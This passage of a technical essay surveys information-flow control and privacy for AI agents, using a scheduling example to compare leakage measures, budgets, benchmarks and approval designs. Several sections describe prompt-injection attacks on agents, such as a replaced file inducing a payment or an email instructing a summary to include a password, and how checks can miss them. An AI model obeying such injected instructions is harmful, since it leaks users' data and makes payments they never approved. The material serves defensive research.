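Karl can also get his answer without anyone writing a release policy. Costa and colleagues guarantee only explicit secrecy for their tracker, and this property tolerates implicit flows. Its test works as follows:

1. Run the agent on stored data $d_1$ and record the tool calls it makes, with their arguments. Together, the calls act as a function $g$ that turns one state of the stored data into another.
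2. Apply the same calls to other stored data $d_2$ that has the same public part.
3. Compare the public parts of the two results. They must be equal.

In symbols, with $=_L$ meaning that two states agree on all public data,

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

A test of noninterference would rerun the *agent* on $d_2$ and let it choose its calls again, whereas a test of explicit secrecy only repeats the calls from the first run. Suppose the assistant accepts Karl's invitation because Thursday is free. Repeating "accept" on a calendar where Thursday is full still sends Karl an acceptance, so the two results match. A run in which the assistant declines passes for the same reason. Explicit secrecy therefore holds even though Karl learns whether Ruth is free.

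A tool that copies a private file into a public folder fails the test, because the same call puts different text in the folder if the file's contents change. But the definition treats the conversation as part of the agent's control rather than as stored data. Taken literally, it would pass an assistant whose model read "dentist at 10" and typed those words into an email, because the same call would send the same words even if the stored data changed. The tracker is stricter because it gives the model's output the label of everything in the conversation, so a confidentiality check would block that email.

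Costa and colleagues choose this weaker guarantee because they find noninterference too restrictive. They note that TaintDroid, which tracks private data on phones, and web browsers rely on the same compromise. The weaker guarantee also protects well against prompt injection, since none of the benchmark's attacks achieved a forbidden result with their policies switched on.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that such a compromise is hard to audit. FIDES can also let through values with few possible options, such as yes or no. Someone reviewing a run can't tell whether such a value was a harmless, intended release or a leak. They also argue that explicit secrecy is weakest in systems where data easily turns into control. An agent is such a system, because the text it reads helps determine what it does next.

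Systems can block implicit flows and still allow releases. In Laminar, a system by Roy and colleagues, code may read secrets only inside marked blocks. If code in a block branches on a secret and then tries to change a public variable, Laminar raises an error, hides it from the rest of the program and continues after the block. Code outside can't tell which branch ran, except through timing or a block that never finishes. To make that information public, the program must use its right to release it.

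Garby and colleagues take the same approach for agents. They proved noninterference for a language that includes an explicit instruction for reclassifying data. Their experiments use this instruction for integrity, to mark untrusted data as trusted, but the same proof covers releases of private data if the two kinds of label swap roles. The proof shows that reclassifying one kind of label doesn't weaken the guarantee for the other, but it doesn't limit how much a program reclassifies, so a release instruction of this kind would still need a $D$.

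On the banking tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with the instruction and 30 without it when using Qwen3.7-plus. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 and 26. These results are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way, but some failures clearly occurred because integrity checks, as with FIDES, block tasks that tell the agent to follow an untrusted file.

The instruction also made a new attack possible. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task that required the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had approved the use of the file before seeing its contents, and without that approval the attack failed. An explicit release can likewise let out the wrong information if someone approves it without checking what it contains.

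Neither approach gets around the impossibility proof. If an assistant always answers Karl correctly, any guarantee it satisfies must allow different emails for different calendars. Noninterference relative to $D$ allows them by specifying what Karl may learn, while explicit secrecy allows them by not covering what he can infer from the agent's choices. A task that requires a flow can therefore succeed without declassification only under a guarantee that doesn't cover that flow.

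Under the weaker guarantee, nobody has to write a release function or answer approval requests, which Kravchenko and colleagues warn can wear people out until they stop paying attention. If Ruth asks her assistant to accept or decline one invitation, the answer reveals one bit that she wanted to send anyway. But explicit secrecy doesn't limit how many bits a series of such choices can reveal. Thirty-four yes-or-no choices are enough to identify any ten-digit account number. An integrity check makes it harder for an attacker to arrange such a series, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking by mistake while following trusted instructions.

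Explicit releases take more work to set up, and they depend on people choosing the right $D$ and on the release programs being correct. But they let Ruth say in advance what Karl may learn, and they let a reviewer look up which releases took place. That seems worth the effort when an agent makes many decisions from the same private data, or when the data belongs to someone other than its user. For an occasional yes or no about the user's own calendar, explicit secrecy may be enough.

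## How much must a task reveal?

Choosing the smallest release function that still lets Ruth's assistant answer Karl requires a measure of how much each reply tells him.

The usual unit is the bit. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. More generally, a reply that had probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so surprising replies carry more than expected ones. The average over all possible replies is the reply's entropy, written $\mathrm{Ent}(b)$ for a reply $b$. If the assistant chooses partly at random, some of that entropy comes from the random choice and tells Karl nothing about Ruth. Subtracting it leaves the mutual information between the private data $h$ and the reply:

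$$I(h;b) = \mathrm{Ent}(b) - \mathrm{Ent}(b \mid h).$$

### Four replies to Karl

In the earlier case, each of Ruth's eight working hours, from 9 to 5, is free with probability 1/2, so all 256 calendars are equally likely. If no hour is free, the assistant replies "none".

Sending the whole grid singles out one calendar in 256, which takes $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits.

Naming the earliest free hour reveals much less. The $i$-th hour is the first free one with probability $1/2^i$, so naming it carries $i$ bits. "None" has probability 1/256 and carries 8 bits. The average is

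$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{i}{2^i} + \frac{8}{256} = 2 - \frac{1}{128} \approx 1.99.$$

Karl would learn exactly the same by asking about 9 o'clock, then 10, and so on until he got a yes.

Now suppose the assistant picks one of the free hours at random. "None" still has probability 1/256, and each hour comes up with probability 255/2048, so the reply's entropy is about 3.025 bits. If $k$ hours are free, $\log_2 k$ bits of that come from the random choice. On average this amounts to

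$$\sum_{k=1}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\frac{\log_2 k}{256} \approx 1.893 \text{ bits},$$

which leaves about 1.13 bits about Ruth's calendar.

Finally, answering yes or no about one particular hour reveals 1 bit, but half the time the answer is no and Karl still has no meeting time.

Karl can learn different things from the same reply, depending on which of the two rules for naming an hour the assistant follows. If he hears "2 o'clock" and knows the assistant always names the earliest free hour, he can infer that Ruth is busy from 9 until 2. If he knows it picks a free hour at random, the chance that any other given hour is free drops only from 50% to about 43%.

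### Why the random choice reveals the least

No rule that names a free hour whenever there is one, and otherwise replies "none", reveals less than the random choice. The proof starts from any such rule and shuffles the hours:

1. Put the eight hours in a different order, apply the rule as if that were the order of the day, and translate the answer back. The result is still a free hour. Since all calendars are equally likely, the reordered rule reveals as much as the original.
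2. Let the assistant secretly pick one of the $8!$ orders at random and apply the rule in that order. This combined rule treats all free hours alike, so it names each of them with equal probability. It is the random choice.
3. If Karl knew which order the assistant had picked, he would learn as much as from the original rule. Hiding the order from him can't tell him more.

So averaging a rule over reorderings can't raise the mutual information, and 1.13 bits is the minimum. Offering several free hours doesn't lower this, because Karl could pick one at random himself and would then have a reply of the kind the proof covers. An assistant that lied on fully booked days, naming an hour at random instead of replying "none", would reduce it to about 1.10 bits.

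The proof requires the order to stay secret. If Karl can predict the random choice, perhaps because he knows how the software generates it, the figure goes back up to 1.99 bits. The assistant must also remember what it told him. If it picks a new random hour each time Karl repeats the question, he will eventually hear every free hour, whereas repeating "the earliest is 10" tells him nothing new. The proof also assumes that the hours are alike. If Ruth is nearly always free at noon, always naming noon when possible reveals less than choosing at random.

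The same approach gives a minimum for any task. With $C(x,h)$ as the set of correct public behaviours, it is

$$\min I(h;b) \quad \text{over all rules that choose } b \text{ only from } C(x,h).$$

This minimum is zero exactly when one behaviour is correct for every possible private state, so a task is flow-requiring if its minimum is above zero for some public facts $x$. When exactly one of eight hours is free, and each is equally likely to be the free one, a correct reply has to reveal 3 bits. The minimum can also be tiny. When Karl proposes 100 slots and Ruth is busy in just one, picking a free slot at random reveals about 0.014 bits.

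### Small answers add up

Eight yes-or-no questions, one for each hour, recover the whole grid. Each answer carries one bit, and none of them overlaps with the others. For any series of replies, the total follows from the chain rule:

$$I(h;b_1,\dots,b_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(h;b_i \mid b_1,\dots,b_{i-1}).$$

A reply's contribution is what it reveals beyond the earlier replies. This can be nothing, as when Karl repeats a question, or more than the reply would reveal alone. Suppose Karl wants to know whether Ruth is free at 10 o'clock. He asks whether her status is the same at 10 and 11, then whether she is free at 11. Either answer alone leaves the odds for 10 o'clock even, but together they tell him whether she is free then. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) calls this compositional privacy leakage and studies it in groups of agents whose replies look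 harmless individually.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the chain rule to bound what a chain of agents reveals in total, given a limit on what each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secrets. The bound assumes that the agents' secrets are independent of one another, so it doesn't apply to two assistants that both hold Ruth's calendar.

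### Limits on the form of an answer

A designer can limit leakage by fixing the set of possible replies, even without knowing how likely each one is. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. A yes-or-no reply therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among nine options, such as eight hours and "none", carries at most 3.17 bits.

Costa and colleagues build such limits into the labels of FIDES. When the planner asks the quarantined model a question, it also specifies the type of answer, which can be yes or no, one item from a list, or free text. The model can't return anything else. The application records the type next to the ordinary label, and a policy can use it, for instance to allow a yes or no where it would block free text.

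This cap holds even if a hostile email takes over the quarantined model, because the model can still return only one of the listed values. But the planner has to fix the list without looking at the private data, since the list itself could otherwise reveal information about that data. The cap also applies to a single answer, so somebody has to count the answers to limit the total revealed.

There is no useful cap on how much free text can reveal. The language model Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens (words or pieces of words), so each token can carry up to 17.2 bits, and two are enough to encode a ten-digit account number. Real replies carry far less, but they can still leak secrets. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) recovered four-digit secrets exactly in up to 82% of cases from a model's answers to unrelated, innocent requests.

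As with APPA's severity levels, capping how much an answer can reveal doesn't give permission to release it. In FIDES, a yes or no to "Is Ruth pregnant?" keeps the reader set {Ruth} unless a policy explicitly allows the release of answers of that type. The type also doesn't control which facts the answer depends on. An assistant that offers Karl 10 o'clock unless a medical appointment conflicts with it picks from the same nine replies as one that uses only the free hours.

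The published results for FIDES don't show how well typed answers work in practice. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their experiments because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

### What scheduling assistants reveal

CalBench, a scheduling benchmark by Zou and colleagues, measures how much assistants reveal when they schedule meetings through conversation. Five assistants each manage a calendar with 16 slots. They arrange five meetings one after another, and three assistants take part in each meeting. Calendars start out 60%, 80% or 100% full, and some appointments can't move. The penalty for moving an appointment is the same for all appointments in half of the 90 tasks and varies in the rest.

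The leakage measure comes from older research on distributed scheduling and is called Valuations of Possible States. It assumes that an observer starts out thinking each slot is as likely to be occupied as not, and adds up how far these beliefs move:

$$\mathrm{VPS} = \sum_{\text{slots } k} \left| \mathrm{Bel}[k] - 0.5 \right|.$$

Learning one slot with certainty adds 0.5. For simple scheduling programs, whose messages have fixed meanings, Zou and colleagues compute the beliefs directly. For language models, they ask each assistant after every round how its beliefs about the others' calendars have changed, and count only changes towards the truth. An outside model that read the messages found more leakage than the assistants reported, so Zou and colleagues treat the figures as a lower bound.

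| Model | Meetings arranged, equal penalties | VPS | Meetings arranged, varied penalties | VPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 5.30 | 77.0% | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83.2% | 5.38 | 76.8% | 4.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 8.90 | 78.5% | 7.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 8.87 | 81.7% | 8.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93.3% | 10.49 | 79.3% | 8.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 13.68 | 84.2% | 12.85 |
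| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.6% | 19.18 | 84.4% | 15.27 |

With varied penalties, the models that revealed more also tended to arrange more meetings. The pattern is weaker with equal penalties, where DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed nearly twice as much as Qwen 3.6 Plus but arranged fewer meetings. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, especially since each worked in mixed teams and depended on its teammates.

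The kind of information an assistant withholds seems to matter as much as the amount. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little, but it shared the burden of moving appointments least evenly when penalties varied. It mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less but shared the burden most evenly.

The simple programs give a cleaner comparison, because two of them follow the same procedure with different settings. With equal penalties, the setting that offers many slots at once arranged every meeting at a VPS of 25.05. The setting that guards privacy had a VPS of zero and arranged 45.8%. Another program, in which everyone sends one participant the cost of every slot, also arranged every meeting, at a VPS of 12.40. So the first setting revealed about twice as much as it had to. (Zou and colleagues caution against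 comparing these values with those of the language models.)

None of the language models leaked the private descriptions of appointments, such as a visit to an eating-disorder clinic. But they had been instructed not to share such details with anyone outside the meeting, so this doesn't show what they would do without that instruction.

### Choosing the least revealing message that suffices

*MNC* presents a way to choose what to send, called Minimum-Necessary Communication. The application's developers write a list of possible messages for each kind of task. For scheduling, it might contain the full explanation, a redacted summary, a statement that a slot works, and a single chosen slot. The system then does the following:

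1. It removes messages that contain forbidden information.
2. It removes messages that wouldn't let the recipient complete the task.
3. It sends whichever of the remaining messages has the lowest estimated risk.

The system finds the least revealing option only among those the developers listed. If they had listed only the whole grid and the earliest free hour, the system would choose the earliest hour, even though a random free hour reveals less. The risk estimate, which may come from hand-written rules or a trained model, can also be wrong.

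Each message also carries conditions on its later use: its purpose, who may receive it, how long it remains valid, and whether anyone may forward it, log it or store it in memory. A monitor enforces these conditions, and anything derived from the message inherits conditions at least as strict. The monitor can't control what Karl does with the message once it is in his own mailbox. In a test with identical text, a system that only rewrote messages allowed 99.9% of forbidden later uses. Enforcing the conditions cut this to 0.4% and still let through 99.6% of permitted deliveries. A simpler monitor cut forbidden uses to 0.8%, so most of the gain comes from having a monitor at all.

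The main test used 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents with private constraints must coordinate, and ran each with three models. When agents shared everything, they completed 37.3% of the tasks, and an attacker who saw their internal messages guessed private facts 32.6 percentage points more accurately than from the public result alone. With the core method, they completed 56.7%, and the attacker's advantage fell to 3.5 points. When agents could send only short receipts, they completed 52.8% and the attacker's advantage was also 3.5 points, so most of the privacy gain came from keeping messages short. Sending less also helped the agents finish their tasks, perhaps because small models handle short, structured messages better.

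Short messages aren't always enough, so *MNC* includes 400 harder cases that require evidence drawn from private data and may have no safe short answer. The agents could also hand the work to a trusted broker, a component that is allowed to see the private data but returns only an authorized result.

| Method | Tasks completed | Cases with forbidden exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 86.5% | 58.4% |
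| Core method | 68.4% | 4.2% |
| Core method with a cumulative budget | 64.1% | 2.9% |
| The same, with a trusted broker | 80.4% | 1.6% |

The core method gave up on 22.8% of these cases. Agents called the broker in 41.6% of cases, and it recovered many of those the core method had given up on. But in the MAGPIE test, adding the broker lowered the completion rate from 47.3% to 37.8%, because the other agents often failed to use its results in their plans.

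The three models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Current models would probably handle the broker's results better, and current attackers would probably infer more from the same messages. *MNC* doesn't claim a general privacy guarantee. It also doesn't claim to be better than systems such as FIDES, since it compared itself only with simplified stand-ins for them.

### Budgets

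A cumulative budget counts every release toward a fixed total and allows no more once that total is reached. Whoever sets the total has to trade leakage against completed tasks. *MNC* varied its budget between 0.1 and 2.0 on its own risk scale. At 0.1, agents completed 42.1% of the tasks and the attacker's advantage was 1.2 points. At 1.0, they completed 56.7% and the advantage was 4.8 points. At 2.0, the advantage rose to 6.2 points, but agents completed no more tasks than at 1.0.

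Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, measure releases in bits, but not bits of mutual information. They compare an observer's best chance of guessing a secret before and after a release:

$$\text{cost} = \log_2 \frac{\text{best chance after}}{\text{best chance before}}.$$

This is a form of min-entropy leakage. With a budget of 4 bits, the chance of a correct guess can rise by a factor of at most 16.

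OCELOT checks each outgoing message in four steps. A local model marks the sensitive parts and proposes what to do with each: keep it, make it coarser, replace it with a template, black it out or drop it. An ordinary program then checks the marks and looks up a disclosure score for each proposal, assuming the worst about anything the model failed to mark properly. It multiplies the score by 1, 2 or 4 depending on how much the recipient is trusted. If the total would exceed the task's budget, it tries a less revealing version or blocks the message.

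In one example, an agent buys a plane ticket. The passenger's name counts as 1.2 bits and the date of birth as 1.4, so sending both to the airline uses 2.6 of the 4 available bits. If the recipient were less trusted, the total would double to 5.2 bits and exceed the limit.

Xie and Li prove that the recorded charges never exceed the budget, whatever the local model does. Only experiments can show whether the charges reflect real leakage. They set the charges by having two language models try to guess the secrets, then tested those charges against two stronger models. The charges covered the actual leakage in 92.1% of cases, or 95.3% with a safety margin.

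Xie and Li tested OCELOT on their own benchmark of 500 tasks, where it completed 91.3% and leaked 0.31 bits on average. CaMeL completed 62.3% and leaked 0.52 bits, because it can only allow or refuse a release. When Xie and Li added a budget to an existing leakage monitor without letting it release coarser versions, completion fell from 89.8% to 78.4%. The leakage figures exclude whatever goes to services that the task requires, such as the airline, so they measure avoidable leakage and omit much of what the task has to reveal.

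The ticket example also shows how much the number of bits a disclosure reveals depends on what the observer is assumed to know already. Someone who receives a date of birth knows it for certain, so counting the disclosure as 1.4 bits implies that they already had a 38% chance of guessing it. If every day in a century were equally likely, the disclosure would reveal about 15 bits, nearly four times the whole budget. The example's numbers are placeholders, but fully disclosing any secret with more than 16 equally likely values would exceed a 4-bit budget.

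*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an ordinary written answer can reveal about a private document. In its system, a small model on the user's device reads the document, and a large model in the cloud helps write the answer. The cloud receives only the approved question and the answer so far. A ledger, kept in nats (about 1.44 bits each), limits how far the document may move the answer from what public information alone would produce.

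The test used school maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud. With no limit on disclosure, the smaller of two local models improved from 41% correct to 83%. Each answer was counted as revealing an average of 52 to 72 nats, depending on the local model, because the step-by-step solutions repeated the private numbers. With a limit of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed near what the cloud model achieved alone. When the cloud instead wrote a program with placeholders, which the device ran on the real numbers, 69% of the answers were correct and nothing private left the device. Much of the counted disclosure evidently came from writing out the solutions step by step, and the task itself required less.

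Researchers disagree about how steadily leakage builds up. In Xie and Li's tests with long tasks, leakage grew roughly linearly under most filters that judged each message separately, and passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that more than 60% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, both across all channels and in tool calls alone, with no sign of sustained accumulation later. The results may differ partly because that paper counted distinct protected values that had been disclosed, a measure that wouldn't capture a slow build-up of hints.

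Budgets also have to cover the right period. Xie and Li's budget applies to one task. Yuan and colleagues note that budgets add up across answers, so ten answers about the same document at 4 nats each allow 40 nats in total. If Karl writes every week, a budget that resets each time doesn't limit what he learns over a year.

### Why bits are a poor measure of harm

The three measures rank the replies to Karl differently. The table shows the average for each, with guessing measured by Karl's chance of getting Ruth's entire calendar right.

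| Reply | Mutual information | Gain in guessing | VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 8 bits | 8 bits | 4 |
| The earliest free hour | 1.99 bits | 3.17 bits | 0.996 |
| A random free hour | 1.13 bits | 3.17 bits | 0.996 |
| Yes or no about one hour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Of the three measures, only mutual information gives different values for picking the earliest free hour and picking a random one. A designer using either of the other two would see no reason to prefer the random choice.

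A low average can also include rare but complete disclosures. If an assistant sends someone's six-digit code 29% of the time and otherwise sends nothing, it reveals an average of 4 nats, or 5.8 bits, of the code's 19.9 bits. Yuan and colleagues calculate that their guarantee at 4 nats allows a 34% chance of guessing such a code.

The larger problem is that bits measure how unpredictable an answer is, regardless of its subject. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a certain illness. If an assistant tells anyone who asks whether Ruth has it, the answer reveals only about 0.0015 bits on average, because it is nearly always no. Telling Karl whether she is free at 10 reveals 1 bit, almost 700 times as much, even though most people would much rather share their availability than whether they are ill.

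Counting explicit mentions of private facts doesn't solve this either. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had assistants write routine messages for users with a sensitive condition on record, such as diabetes or financial distress. One hotel booking asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies but never mentions diabetes. When instructed to protect privacy, three leading models named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases. But another model, which read up to five versions of each message, put the condition among its top three guesses 16.2 to 25.2 percentage points more often for users who had it than for users who didn't.

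None of the tested tasks required the assistant to act on the condition, so the minimum leakage about it was zero. Asking whether the room has a fridge, without saying why, would have been enough. Under a single budget in bits, an unnecessary hint about the condition would count the same as any other small release, and there might be no room left for the free hour that Karl needs. Separate limits for separate facts are closer to what people care about. For example, the assistant could be allowed to tell Karl about up to two hours of availability a week, but nothing about Ruth's health.

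## Who may authorize the release?

Someone has to decide that Karl may learn about two of Ruth's free hours a week but nothing about her health. Existing agent systems get such decisions from six sources, and most systems combine several.

| Source of permission | What it can draw on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original request | What the user wants done | The request is vague, or its meaning depends on a stranger's email |
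| The data's owner | How sensitive the data is | The owner doesn't answer, or doesn't know why the recipient needs it |
| A written policy | Labels, recipients and types of data | Its writer didn't foresee the case |
| A human approving each message | The exact text and recipient | The human stops reading carefully |
| Trusted code | Exact values and formats | Its checks are too broad, or too narrow to be useful |
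| A language model acting as judge | The meaning of a text, including paraphrases | It misses a disguised disclosure |

### When a request counts as permission

If Ruth types "Tell Karl one hour when I'm free on Thursday", she has authorized the release of one hour. The assistant can rely on this as long as nobody else can change what it releases. This condition is called robust declassification. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, explain it by comparing two attackers: one who interferes with the system must not learn more than one who only watches. Their example is a single line:

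```
p = u * s
```

Here `s` is secret, and the attacker can see `p` and change `u`. If `u` starts at 0, an attacker who only watches sees 0 whatever the secret is, but one who sets `u` to 1 can read the secret.

For an agent, let $u_0$ be the untrusted input when the attacker leaves it alone, and $u$ any input the attacker could put in its place. Robustness then requires

$$\mathrm{Obs}(x,u_0,h) = \mathrm{Obs}(x,u_0,h') \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Obs}(x,u,h) = \mathrm{Obs}(x,u,h').$$

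If an attacker can't tell two private states apart by watching the system, they must not be able to do so by interfering with it. A test of this requirement needs four runs, one for each combination of two private states and two untrusted inputs.

*A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) requires that an attacker influence neither the decision to disclose information nor the choice of what to disclose. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) also restricts the attacker's influence over when the disclosure happens. For example, if Karl could make the assistant report Ruth's next free hour whenever he liked, he could track how her calendar fills up.

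Like Rushby's definition, robustness doesn't limit how much information gets out. An assistant that published Ruth's whole calendar every morning would be robust, so the system still needs a release function $D$.

Setting permissions before the agent reads anything is one way to keep an attacker from influencing them. In *Trident* (2026), a separate model writes the policy when the task starts. This model never sees tool results or the planner's proposals, so a malicious email can't trick it into loosening the policy. It also can't learn from a legitimate email that the policy is too strict, but the user can ask it to amend the policy.

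### Microsoft's rule for posting to a channel

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel combines a user's request, a written rule and human approval. It has three steps:

1. If only trusted data has influenced the conversation that produced the call, allow the post.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members. If all of them may read the content, allow the post.
3. Otherwise, show the user which members would gain access and let the user decide.

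In a sample tool call, an agent tries to post that a new model will be announced on Friday. The conversation is untrusted, so the call fails the first test. The content has two permitted readers, and the call passes the second test if they are the only members of the channel. If a third person has joined, the user gets a warning that identifies that person.

The second step releases nothing. The first is meant to provide robust declassification by preventing prompt injections from triggering a release, but it checks only whether the conversation is trusted, not whether the content is.

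Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to post a summary of her emails. A quarantined model writes the summary, and the planner passes it on unread. The conversation is still trusted, so the rule allows the post. But one of the emails may contain an instruction to include a password from another. The attacker would then have changed what was released without triggering the release, which full robustness forbids. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference (Technical Report)* (2025) gives a stricter rule, under which a program may not release data that is both secret and untrusted. That rule would block the password, along with every summary of private emails that strangers sent Ruth.

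Microsoft has built information-flow checks into two prototypes. One is an experimental option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and covers selected GitHub tools. The other is a security module in the Microsoft Agent Framework that lets developers choose whether to block a call that violates the policy or refer it to a human. Microsoft also proposes that the server providing a tool can supply the tool's policy. The tool's supplier may therefore write the release rule, and the user has to trust the supplier to write a good one.

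### When the reason to reply is untrusted

"Answer Karl's email about meeting on Thursday" is harder to treat as permission, because Ruth asked for a reply but left its contents partly up to Karl. His email is the reason to reply, but it is also untrusted. If he adds a question about the rest of the month, he may learn about that as well as Thursday. Karl can learn more by choosing his words than he would have by only watching, so the release is not robust.

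Under Microsoft's policy, the conversation becomes untrusted once the assistant has read Karl's email. If the same rule covered emails, a reply based on Ruth's private calendar would therefore go to her for approval.

Password checks have the same structure. A login page has to reveal whether a guess is right, and the guess comes from an untrusted user. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) explains that a language enforcing robust declassification requires the program to *endorse* the guess first, or deliberately mark it as trusted. *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) had extended robustness to allow such endorsements.

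Endorsement can be dangerous too. If the guess carries a secret label, faulty code can pass in the stored password as the guess, letting in an attacker who doesn't know it. Cecchetti and colleagues also describe a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't see Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus 1". They propose a rule called transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if the person who supplied it could have read it.

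Under this rule, the order of steps matters for Ruth's assistant. Karl can read his own email, so the assistant may ask Ruth to endorse it in its original form. But if the assistant reads her calendar before writing a note about what Karl seems to want, the note may contain details that Karl never knew. Endorsing the note could carry those details into the reply.

There are four practical ways to handle Karl's email:

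- Ruth reads it herself and gives a specific instruction, such as "offer him one hour on Thursday". This is robust if the assistant ignores the email, but Ruth does part of the work.
- Ruth endorses the email, and the assistant acts on whatever it contains.
- A quarantined model extracts only the day Karl asks about. Ordinary code checks that it is one of the next ten working days and releases one free hour on it.
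- Ruth approves the finished reply.

With the third option, Karl can still choose among ten days, so the release is not strictly robust. But however he words his request, he can only get a free hour on one of those days, and capping the number of replies limits what he can learn by asking repeatedly. This option seems best for routine scheduling. If Karl asks something the code doesn't cover, Ruth still has to look at the reply.

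### How often a human must decide

Kolluri and colleagues measured how often different agents would need a human's approval on the AgentDojo benchmark. They compared four designs:

- The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call, such as sending a message.
- The basic agent with flow checks needs approval only when a call fails a check.
- FIDES also hides untrusted data in variables.
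- Prudentia, their own design, builds on FIDES. It tells the planner about the labels and policies, and makes it justify opening a variable before it does so.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the contents of a variable. If an email contains a list of ten chores, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. Prudentia does not ask for endorsement when it needs the data only to answer the user and no consequential call will follow.

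Each cell below gives the total number of approvals on completed tasks, followed by the share of all tasks completed without any approvals. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Agent design | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 59.4; 28.0% | 48.2; 24.3% | 48.6; 32.8% | 52.0; 35.1% |
| Basic with flow checks | 39.4; 38.4% | 32.4; 35.5% | 34.6; 42.5% | 40.4; 43.4% |
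| FIDES | 7.8; 50.3% | 18.8; 50.1% | 36.8; 53.2% | 41.3; 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 23.8; 42.5% | 16.4; 59.1% | 19.2; 59.4% | 7.3; 72.7% |

With GPT-5 and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 80.0% of the tasks and needed about one approval for every eleven it completed. The basic agent completed 72.3% and needed about three approvals for every four. FIDES did better than Prudentia with GPT-4o, an older model without the newer models' reasoning training. However, its count of 7.8 approvals is low partly because it completed only 56.3% of the tasks and the count excludes the rest.

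No human took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that failed a check and assumed that a human would approve them in successful runs and stop any call caused by an attack. The results therefore show how many approval requests each design would produce, but not how well people would decide on them. Frequent requests wear people out, so people might well make better decisions with seven requests than with fifty, but the experiments didn't test that.

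The figures also don't measure how often someone would have to release private data. As in the experiments by Costa and colleagues, many of the failed checks probably concerned untrusted text rather than secrets.

Kolluri and colleagues considered letting Prudentia also ask users to declassify data, which would permanently lower its confidentiality label. They decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The same sales figure may be fine to send to an auditor but not to Marco, and a user who approves each call can see who the recipient is.

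Endorsing a message can authorize more than the user realizes. Prudentia's policy for outgoing messages, like the first step of Microsoft's, lets the assistant send private data to anyone as long as the conversation is trusted. If Ruth endorses Karl's email, the conversation stays trusted, and the assistant may include her appointments in a reply. She has agreed that the email is safe to act on, but she may not realize that she has also removed the check on what the assistant sends. Requiring separate approval for private content would restore that check, but Ruth would have to answer more questions.

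*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) ties human approval much more tightly to a single message. When sensitive data needs special permission to leave, a human approves one exact text for one recipient. The approval has a deadline and applies only to particular versions of the source data. Changing a word requires a new approval. The source data keeps its label, as with APPA's rulings on single calls. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message was sent, the system treats the approval as used and doesn't send the message again. Approving the release also doesn't make the data trusted, and a human can't waive the separate requirement that the data be trustworthy enough for the operation.

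### Permission to read and permission to tell

A person who approves a message may have no right to release its contents. If Alex's agent tries to send Priya's sales figures to Marco, Microsoft's system prompts Alex for approval. Under the ownership labels of Myers and Liskov, only someone acting for Priya could add Marco as a reader.

Robustness also depends on whose data it is. In *Decentralized Robustness*, Chong and Myers extend the property from a single imagined attacker to people who don't fully trust one another. Nobody an owner distrusts may influence the release of that owner's secrets. Alex's request is trusted from Alex's point of view, but from Priya's only if she lets Alex decide who hears the figures early.

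The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why access rights don't settle such cases. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information comes from. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor will use it for treatment. The doctor's right to read the record doesn't make it proper to tell the patient's employer.

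A set of permitted readers only partly determines whether a release is proper. Suppose Tom and Dana both work in payroll and may open Ruth's sick-leave record to calculate her pay. If Tom's assistant mentions the record to Dana while organizing the office football team, every label check passes, because Dana may read it. The message is still improper, because payroll has the record for a different purpose. Telling an ambulance crew about Ruth's medication, on the other hand, may be proper even if no label lists the crew as readers.

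The conditions that *MNC* attaches to a message come closer to such norms, because they include a purpose as well as a recipient. But somebody still has to know which purposes are acceptable. When no message is safe to send automatically, one of *MNC*'s fallbacks is to ask the user.

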